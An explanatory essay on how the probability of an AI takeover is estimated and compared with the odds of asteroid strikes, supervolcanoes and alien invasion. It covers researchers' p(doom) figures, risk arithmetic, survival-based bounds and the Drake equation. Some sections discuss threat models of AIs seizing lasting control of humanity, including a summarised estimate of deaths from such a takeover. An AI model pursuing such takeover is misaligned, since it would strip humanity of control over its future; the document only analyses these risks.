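# How likely is an AI takeover? Base rates, expert judgement and betting odds compared with asteroids, aliens and other rare catastrophes

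## What does it mean to put a probability on something that has never happened?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. It has never happened, but researchers, forecasters and bookmakers assign probabilities to it, or to the related outcome in which AI wipes out humanity. People then compare these probabilities with the odds of an asteroid strike, a nuclear war or an alien invasion. The informal name for such a probability is p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

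Most people outside the AI industry first saw these numbers in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed both posts the next morning. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views a day later.

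### An outcome, a period and a condition

Coxon gave a date of 2030 but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the period up to September 2036. Commentators soon confused the two. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's time frame to Coxon. The Rundown AI correctly reports in *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning.

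If the risk is the same every year, this slip more than doubles Hubinger's estimate, even though the stated figure is still 10%. September 2026 to the end of 2030 is a little over four years, so a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance in that period. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036.

Forecasts can also differ in the outcome they cover. Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks, in a post the same night, used the broader phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who put p(doom) at 30% and 10% may therefore disagree only about what counts as doom.

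The meaning of a forecast also depends on whether it is conditional. In a follow-up post, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His estimate of over 10% is unconditional, so it already accounts for the possibility that no superintelligence arrives by 2036. If, purely for illustration, superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by then and lesser systems posed no danger of extinction, the chance of extinction *given* superintelligence would have to be above 20%.

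Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board that same week. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it "without more robust alignment", and he wrote that most people could die if that happens, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports. We can't tell from their statements whether he or Hubinger is more worried, because Christiano's concerns a different outcome, depends on a stated condition and gives no time period.

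### Four outcomes that people call doom

Takeover, global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe overlap, and much of the muddle about AI risk comes from sliding between them.

A takeover need not kill anyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that even AIs hostile enough to seize effectively all power might leave people alive, because sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs would eventually command. A very slight preference for human survival could be enough. The post's guess is that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people then alive, with around a 25% chance of outright extinction, mostly from industrial expansion that makes the Earth unlivable. One reader commented that he could not give more than a 10–15% chance to the AIs caring even a little,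 which would make extinction far more likely. The case that matters for the definitions is a takeover without mass deaths.

The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event or process in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a proposal to count any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, meets that threshold but falls well short of the 10% one. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could be a global catastrophe without causing extinction. One team of modellers estimates that it could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocks the sun, while another team expects much less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges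 such a war unlikely to end the species directly.

Extinction is the end of the human species, though the largest forecasting tournament on these risks, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe usually means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of that potential, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he means the potential of humanity or its descendants. So if *Homo sapiens* died out but left successors who carried on whatever was worth carrying on, that would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

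An existential catastrophe could happen with no extinction, no mass death and no AI in charge. For example, a human dictatorship could take over the world and make itself impossible to remove. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that the slide into a lasting dystopia could involve little or no bloodshed. Even specialists have not settled exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and begins by admitting that "it is not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

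### Frequency and degree of belief

Even when the outcome, the period and the condition are all fixed, a probability of "10%" can mean two quite different things.

One is a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give as an example the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States, which was 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007. Somebody counted the deaths and divided. (This is a risk to one person. In a country of 280 million it amounts to about 80 deaths a year, so the chance that *somebody* dies is close to certain. Comparisons between "your odds of dying in X" and "the odds that X happens" go wrong on exactly this point.)

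A probability can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, given the evidence they have. Bets are a common way to measure this. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% would be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, if the prize were the same.

Nobody can rerun the decade from 2026 to 2036 a thousand times and count the runs in which AI kills everyone, so Hubinger's figure can only be a degree of belief. Shendruk calls it a hunch with a percent sign. She contrasts it with the chance of rain, which rests on physics and centuries of records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a hundred years of aviation data. Her description of the number is fair, but it doesn't settle whether such a hunch deserves any weight. According to Axios, the same gap separates labs from the public. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand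 for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while the public hears it as it would hear a safety engineer giving the failure rate of an aircraft.

Some thinkers have doubted that one-off events can have probabilities; Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. The standard reply is that every event is a one-off if you describe it closely enough. There will be only one 12 March 2027, but forecasters still give it a chance of rain because they treat it as one of many similar days.

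A more practical argument for numbers is that words are easier to misread. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his joint chiefs of staff about the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put the odds of success at roughly 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy took this to mean better odds. Coxon's "could kill us all" has the same weakness, since a reader could take it to mean one chance in two or one in a thousand.

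### Letting frequencies inform a belief

A degree of belief can be based on how often something has happened before. Say a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. Over the past year it ran 250 times and was late 30 times, or 12% of the time. This is its *base rate* of lateness, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. The set of cases she counted is her *reference class*. She could have chosen another, such as all trains on the line or only Monday trains, and might have got a different base rate. When an event has no close precedent, the choice of reference class can matter more than the counting. The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that Mellers and Tetlock belonged to, trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the case.

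Suppose it snowed on 25 of those 250 days, and the train was late on 12 of them. The *conditional probability* of a late train, given snow, is 12 in 25, or 48%. On the other 225 days it was late 18 times, or 8%. These two figures and the overall 12% are all correct, but they cover different sets of days. To get the overall figure from the conditional ones, she weights each by how often its condition holds. A tenth of 48% plus nine tenths of 8% is 12%.

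The same arithmetic applies to takeover. A person who puts takeover at 10%, and accepts Redwood Research's guess of 25% for extinction given takeover, should put extinction by that route at 2.5%. The periods need checking here too, because the post counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, while Hubinger's window ends after ten years.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Degrees of belief about one-off events can be tested in the same way by pooling forecasts of many such events. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions about world politics, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Its combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about 86% of the time.

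Good calibration is not enough. The commuter could say "12%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecast would be no use on a snowy day. Forecasting tournaments therefore use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Saying 12% every day gives her an average score of 0.106. If she says 48% when it snows and 8% when it doesn't, her average is 0.091.

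There is no pool of past results for checking forecasts of human extinction, and a single result reveals little. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by September 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. They have given survival a 90% and a 99.9% chance, so if humanity is still here at that date, the outcome will favour the second forecast over the first by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

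### From yearly risk to longer periods

Geologists and astronomers tend to state risk per year, while AI forecasts usually cover the period up to a given date, or a decade or a century. The estimates have to be converted to the same length of time before they can be compared.

Adding up the years doesn't quite work. Roll a die four times and the chance of at least one six is 52%, though four times one sixth is 67%. The way to get it right is to work out the chance of escaping. If the risk in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the chance P that the event happens at some point in the period:

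P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of one in a million a year gives a probability over a century of P = 1 − (0.999999)^100, which is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. For risks this small, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives almost the same answer.

Reversing the formula converts Hubinger's figure of 10% in ten years to an annual risk: p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). This gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year. Simple multiplication becomes misleading over longer periods. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, not 100%.

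Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the N in its "1 in N" form, so 0.01% is 1 in 10,000. This form is easier to read when the percentage would begin with several zeros, but a bigger N means a *smaller* risk, which confuses some people.

| Risk in one year | Over ten years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1% (1 in 100) |
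| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1% (1 in 100) | 9.5% (about 1 in 11) |
| 1.05% (1 in 95) | 10% (1 in 10) | 65% (about 2 in 3) |

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is close to true for asteroids, since the sky in 2090 will be much like the sky today, but almost certainly false for AI. Hubinger thinks the danger from present models is low and fears what comes after them, so "1% a year" is only an average of his view. If the first five years carried no risk, a 10% total would require about 2.1% in each of the remaining five. The 65% in the last row extends his figure to a hundred years of the same danger, which he has not forecast. A danger that comes from one transition, from today's systems to superintelligence, might be over long before then.

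## How are the chances of an asteroid strike and other natural catastrophes worked out?

The risk of an asteroid strike is close to the steady yearly risk that the formula assumes. Astronomers publish two kinds of odds for it. A long-run frequency is how often objects above a given size hit the Earth, and an impact probability is the chance that a particular asteroid hits on a particular date. Both get called "the odds of an asteroid strike", but an impact probability can change quickly. In February 2025, the impact probability of one asteroid fell from 3.1% to 0.004% within a week, while the long-run frequency for objects of its size did not change.

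### Counting what could hit

Craters are the most direct record of past strikes, but erosion has removed many of them, and geologists can date only some of the rest well. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper about biases in such records, accept that telescope searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. Astronomers therefore usually estimate how many objects of a given size come near the Earth's orbit, then multiply that number by the yearly chance that a typical one hits.

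Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated the chance of a strike by an object over 140 metres across. They simulated five million asteroids on realistic orbits and used a NASA service to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth in those 750 million asteroid-years, which gives each object a yearly chance of 4 in a billion. Searches had found 10,502 objects of this size by mid-2023, about 46% of the total based on an average of three studies, so about 22,800 should exist. Multiplying that total by the chance for each object gives a yearly chance of 9 in 100,000, or one strike every 11,000 years.

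The estimate rests on only three simulated hits. Two would have given 6 in 100,000, and four would have given 12. Two other recent studies in their comparison put the chance at 4 in 100,000, which is one strike in 25,000 years. The astronomer Ernst Öpik got nearly the same figure in 1958, when astronomers had found far fewer asteroids. A few estimates lie well outside this range, but the broad agreement suggests that undiscovered asteroids have much the same orbits as the known ones. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) puts the uncertainty in the average interval between strikes at about a factor of two.

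Different methods account for some of that. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) calculates how often an object over 420 metres passes as close to Earth as the asteroid Apophis will in 2029. These are near misses, not strikes. It estimates one every 4,620 years, while an earlier study estimated one every 7,500.

The damage from an asteroid strike depends mostly on the asteroid's size. NASA (2023) estimates that an object of 50 metres could destroy a city, one of 140 metres could devastate a region, and one of a kilometre could have global effects. The frequencies below for 140 metres and one kilometre come from Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats*. Those for the smallest and largest sizes come from The Planetary Society's *Will an asteroid hit Earth*, whose examples are the object that flattened a Siberian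 forest near the Tunguska River in 1908 and the one that killed the dinosaurs.

| Diameter | How often one hits | Chance in a century | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 50 m (Tunguska) | Once or twice in 1,000 years | 10–18% | A city |
| Over 140 m | Once in 25,000 years | 0.4% (1 in 250) | A region |
| Over 1 km | Once in 500,000 years | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | Civilisation |
| About 10 km | Once in 100 million years | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | The species |

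A 140-metre asteroid that landed in mid-ocean might kill nobody. Researchers disagree about whether a one-kilometre asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that some researchers think it would not, and that they expect impacts able to seriously disrupt photosynthesis only about once in 15 million years. Nobody knows whether a 10-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone. The chance of a strike that size is 1 in 100 million a year, so the chance of extinction from one can't be higher and may be a good deal lower.

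The table describes an average century, but we know more about the century ahead because astronomers have already checked most of the big asteroids. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025), searches have found 873 asteroids over a kilometre wide, and about 50 remain to be found. None of the known ones is a threat. If the missing 50 are no more dangerous than the rest, about 5% of the long-run risk remains, which cuts the chance of a one-kilometre strike this century from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 90,000. Comets arriving from the outer solar system would add to that. The search is much less complete for the 140-metre class, where NASA counts 11,343 found and about 14,000 still missing.

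Nugent and colleagues point out that Earth is more likely to be hit by an object over 140 metres across than a given person is to be struck by lightning. As they acknowledge, this compares an event anywhere on Earth with a risk to one individual, so it doesn't mean that an asteroid is more likely than lightning to kill a given person.

### One asteroid and one date

Astronomers first spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, using a telescope in Chile. NASA later reported, based on James Webb Space Telescope measurements, that it was 53 to 67 metres across, about the size of a ten-storey building. It was large enough to wreck a city but not to endanger civilisation.

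Astronomers see an asteroid as a point of light against the stars and can't directly see where it is in space, so they estimate its position each night and adjust the orbit as more observations come in, as one of them explained to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). After a few weeks, many slightly different orbits still fit the observations. Computers run these orbits forward to the date of the possible impact, in this case 22 December 2032, by which time the asteroid's possible positions have spread into a long, thin line. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth.

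This explains how the impact probability can rise even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Suppose for simplicity that the possible positions are spread evenly along the line. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if the line is 1.27 million km long and the Earth is on it, the probability is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.1%. When further observations shorten the line to 100,000 km, the probability either rises to 13%, if the Earth is still on it, or falls to almost zero, if it isn't.

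The impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1% in late January 2025, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification. It reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). One more night of observations reduced it to 1.5%. In its final notice (IAWN, 2025), the network put the probability at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and found no significant chance of an impact in the next century.

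The estimated chance of a lunar impact then followed the same pattern. Webb's observations in spring 2025 improved knowledge of the asteroid's 2032 position by nearly 20%, and the chance that it would hit the Moon rose from 3.8% to 4.3% (NASA, 2025). Two more Webb observations in February 2026 ruled out an impact, and NASA (2026) now expects 2024 YR4 to pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. The estimate changed because astronomers knew the asteroid's path more precisely; NASA stressed that the path itself hadn't shifted.

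The 3.1% wasn't wrong, even though the asteroid was always going to miss, because it described what astronomers knew in the middle of February. It was a degree of belief, like Hubinger's 10%, but it rested on measurements and the laws of motion, which leave very little room for opinion. About 97 in 100 well-calibrated forecasts of 3.1% should end as this one did, with the probability falling to almost zero. Astronomers also get new evidence on the next clear night, which nobody forecasting an AI takeover can count on.

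Almost 2,000 known asteroids have some chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years, according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025), but most of them are very small. Bennu, a larger asteroid about half a kilometre wide, has a 0.037% chance (about 1 in 2,700) of hitting in 2182.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the total risk of human extinction from natural causes by looking at how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and we'd be very lucky to have lasted this long if natural catastrophes wiped out species like ours at a high rate. This method avoids two problems with adding up the separate risks from asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and so on. Nobody knows how likely most of these events would be to kill everyone, and the total would leave out any danger that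 nobody has thought of.

Let m be the yearly rate of extinction, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of getting through T years in a row is then (1 − m)^T, as before, and for small m this is almost exactly

P(survive T years) = exp(−mT)

where exp is the exponential function. Take a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. Over 200,000 years mT is 20, and exp(−20) is about 2 in a billion. With a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is 99.8%.

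Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use that very low rate as their baseline. For every higher rate they ask how much less likely it makes our survival than the baseline does. Since the baseline makes survival almost certain, this ratio, which they call the relative likelihood, is practically equal to exp(−mT). To get a bound, pick a ratio r, set exp(−mT) = r and solve for m:

m = ln(1/r) / T

If r is one in ten, ln(10) is 2.30, and dividing that by 200,000 gives 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If r is one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, and the same division gives 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

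A yearly rate of 1 in 87,000 would make our survival ten times less likely than a negligible rate would. That is a fair reason to doubt that the rate is so high, but not proof. A rate of 1 in 14,000 would make our survival a million times less likely, which is enough to overcome almost anyone's prior opinion. The probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 also depends on how plausible the different rates seemed before you looked at the record, so it isn't necessarily one in ten.

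Over a century, the two upper bounds come to about 0.1% and 0.7%, and the true risk could be far lower. A longer record of human survival lowers the bounds. Fossils from Morocco that may belong to our species are 315,000 years old, and counting from then lowers the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000, assuming our distant ancestors faced much the same dangers as we do.

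We can check the ceiling against the extinction record of other species. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. The median species in the human family tree lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on the correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions, including minor ones, have occurred about once every 30 million years. All of these correspond to annual rates well below the ceiling.

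### Can survivors trust their own record?

An obvious objection to this is that only a species that has survived can work out its own extinction rate, so it will always find an unbroken record of survival, whether the world is safe or it has been lucky. Ćirković and colleagues call the histories that would have left nobody to observe them the *anthropic shadow*, and argue that they make us underestimate the risk.

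Their example involves a volcanic eruption so large that humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving it. If the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%, then about 500 of 1,000 planets like ours have one, and on 450 of those nobody survives. People remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have had an eruption. Survivors who estimated the chance from these histories would get 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the underestimate. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

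Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this worry by adding to their model the time a species takes to become able to study its own past. They tried four versions. In the simplest, this takes one chance step, such as a mutation that makes language possible. Even if that step is extremely improbable, the looser bound only rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

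The effect is so small because lucky survivors would look back on a much shorter history than ours. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the rare ones that produced scientists would have had to do it very quickly. Those scientists would see about 1,000 years of history behind them, rather than the 200,000 we see.

The bound fails if becoming a scientific species takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, with no chance of getting there early. In that case every observer would see a long past, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The mammal figures are also less affected by this problem, since the extinction of some other mammal millions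 of years ago has little to do with whether we are around to count it.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) says he thinks the record needs no correction. He asks us to imagine Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where nothing threatens anyone. Both study the Earth's history and see that life has lasted many generations with few eruptions. Jill can conclude that eruptions are rare, because she would have been there to look whatever had happened on Earth. Jack has the same facts. He could never have discovered a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference to what his evidence supports.

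The arithmetic in the 1,000-planet example is right, and survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But it is a mistake to take survival as given, because survival is itself evidence that the world is fairly safe. A planet in the example has a 55% chance of keeping its people through one period, so its chance of keeping them through twenty in a row is about 6 in a million. Someone whose planet has come through twenty periods should therefore strongly doubt that it is that dangerous.

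Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. He compares Jack to a man who flips a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog barks at some of the heads. If the dog stays silent, few heads have probably come up. But once the man has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further evidence, and he can estimate the bias from his count. Similarly, once Jack knows how many eruptions there have been, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal. Applied to the model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, this reasoning leaves the original bounds unchanged, even if science takes a fixed 200,000 years to develop.

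Thomas's argument seems better, though it rests on a principle he admits is contentious: that Jack should match his beliefs to the known chances without first asking how likely he was to exist. Unless one believes in the rigid timetable, the dispute makes little difference to the bound, which needs either no correction or a modest one.

### Supervolcanoes

There is much less evidence about very large eruptions than about asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often a volcano throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: once every 1.1 million years, from a 2004 study, and once every 17,000 years, from a 2018 study. The estimates differ by a factor of 65, compared with about two for asteroids. Geologists have to work from old ash and collapsed craters because they can't survey future eruptions the way astronomers survey asteroids with telescopes.

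The effect of such an eruption on people is also unclear. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues mention the theory that it cut the human population to around 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are more doubtful, because communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

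If these eruptions happen every 17,000 years, each can have at most about a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. A higher chance would put the extinction rate from volcanoes alone above the survival bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. Much larger outpourings of lava, called flood basalts, may be a greater danger to humanity. Geologists link several of them to mass extinctions, but they happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

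### Dangers without a record

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Our ancestors' survival shows that asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases rarely kill off a species like ours, but we can't use it to estimate the risk from weapons or machines that didn't exist in their time.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Putting T = 81 into the same formula, with the same ratio of one in ten, gives an upper bound of about 1 in 35 a year, compared with 1 in 87,000 for natural causes. Surviving for 81 years is too short a record to rule out a yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war as high as 1 in 35, but that doesn't mean the risk is anywhere near that high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues believe that human-made dangers, including advanced AI, are probably greater than natural ones, but they say this judgement relies far more on speculation.

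For superintelligence, T is zero, so the exponential equals 1 whatever the value of m. The record of human survival is therefore equally consistent with a negligible risk and an enormous one.

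## What can be said about the chance of an alien invasion?

No alien invasion has been recorded either, but unlike a takeover by superintelligence, one has had plenty of time to happen. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of ways to look for alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

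Nobody has found any aliens, so researchers can't count them as astronomers count asteroids. The US Air Force's Project Blue Book left 6% of its 12,000 UFO reports unexplained, but Vidal and colleagues don't think the current data on such sightings strongly support visits from space. To estimate the chance of an invasion, researchers have to extrapolate from humans, model how often civilisations arise, or rely on the Earth's long history without a known takeover.

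### Humanity as a sample of one

In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, Caballero (2022) assumes that aliens would be as likely to invade an inhabited planet as humanity would be once it could reach one. To estimate that probability, he found 51 countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022. He multiplied each country's share of all the invasions by its share of the world's military spending, added up the results, and divided by 195, the number of countries in the world, to get 0.026%. To be cautious, he used an upper value of 0.028%.

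Over the past 50 years, invasions have become about 1.15% rarer each year, while energy use has grown by 2.24% a year. If both trends continue, in about 260 years humanity will use 10^16 watts, the level at which Caballero assumes a civilisation can reach nearby stars. By then, his estimate falls from 0.028% to 0.0014%.

He assumed there are 15,785 civilisations in the galaxy, the upper end of an earlier estimate. If 0.0014% of them are hostile, there are 0.22 hostile civilisations. He divided this by the number of habitable planets, at least 40 billion, to get the chance that a planet we message is home to one. His published result is 0.0000000552%, or about 1 in 1.8 billion. He describes this as around two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) below the 1 in 100 million chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact.

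Caballero's arithmetic is wrong. His inputs give a risk of about 1 in 180 billion, which is 100 times lower than the figure he printed, and the printed figure is only 18 times lower than the asteroid risk. The asteroid risk is also per year while the alien risk is per message, so the two would be comparable only if we sent exactly one message a year.

The 0.026% he starts from is not really the probability of anything. It covers no particular period, and it would halve if 195 peaceful new countries appeared, even though humanity would be just as likely to invade. His table implies 158 invasions in 107 years, or about three every two years, so someone else could use the same record to argue that a species like ours is almost certain to invade.

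We can't learn how much other species differ from us by measuring human aggression, however accurately. Caballero accepts this, saying in Live Science's *4 hostile alien civilizations may lurk in the Milky Way* that we don't know whether all civilisations are like us. (The headline's four come from multiplying 15,785 by 0.028%, so they are civilisations like today's humanity, which couldn't get here.) Any species we contacted would probably be much older than ours, according to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011). A 260-year projection of human trends is therefore a poor guide to such a society, which might be a million years old.

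*Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* (2022) objects that Caballero's method uses questionable hypotheses and leaves out important parameters. Caballero (2025), also titled *Estimating the Prevalence of Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, adds an argument from the link between intelligence and aggression, but that link also comes from humans.

### How many civilisations are there?

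Estimates of the number of civilisations, such as Caballero's 15,785, usually start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed to structure a 1961 meeting:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of these planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

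Most people who use the Drake equation put in a best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. With these guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be expected to have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none would be less than 1 in 10^43.

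If we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. The average is still 100 civilisations, but it comes largely from draws in which most factors are high. When several are low, the product is too small for even 100 billion stars to produce a civilisation.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the real equation. The widest range by far is for how often life begins. Nobody knows how chemistry first produced life, and estimates of the rate could reasonably differ by 200 orders of magnitude. The resulting average is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The team put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%.

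These figures depend on the width of the ranges, which they chose using their own judgement. As a check, they also drew each factor from other researchers' published guesses. The chances of being alone fell to 30% and 10%, which would still make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

The absence of any sign of aliens raises the chance that we are alone. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises that chance only from 52% to 53%, but if civilisations tend to settle the whole galaxy, the fact that none has settled our part of it raises the chance to 99.6%. Radio silence is weak evidence because we haven't listened for long. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that a signal would have reached us in the 65 years since we became able to receive one. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median across their scenarios was under 42%, and it was under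 6% if life elsewhere takes as long to develop technology as it did here.

This uncertainty also affects Caballero's result. If 0.0014% of civilisations are hostile, the average of 27 million civilisations implies about 380 hostile ones in the galaxy. Updating for the lack of settlement lowers the average to 0.072 civilisations, which implies about a one-in-a-million chance that even one hostile civilisation exists. The two answers differ by a factor of several hundred million, although they use the same assumption about hostility.

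### Civilisations that expand

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy, because even a few would matter more than many that don't spread. It starts from the "hard steps" theory, in which intelligent life must complete several evolutionary steps that would each usually take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing n such steps in time t grows as t^n. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

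Most civilisations should then appear on planets around small stars, which can last for trillions of years, so humanity looks strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that if expanding civilisations will soon occupy the whole universe, a species like ours has to appear before that happens or not at all.

They estimated how often such civilisations appear by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical date, and how fast they expand from our not seeing any. Slowly expanding civilisations would be visible as huge patches in the sky, but those expanding at over half the speed of light would arrive not long after their first light reached us. In the model, these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

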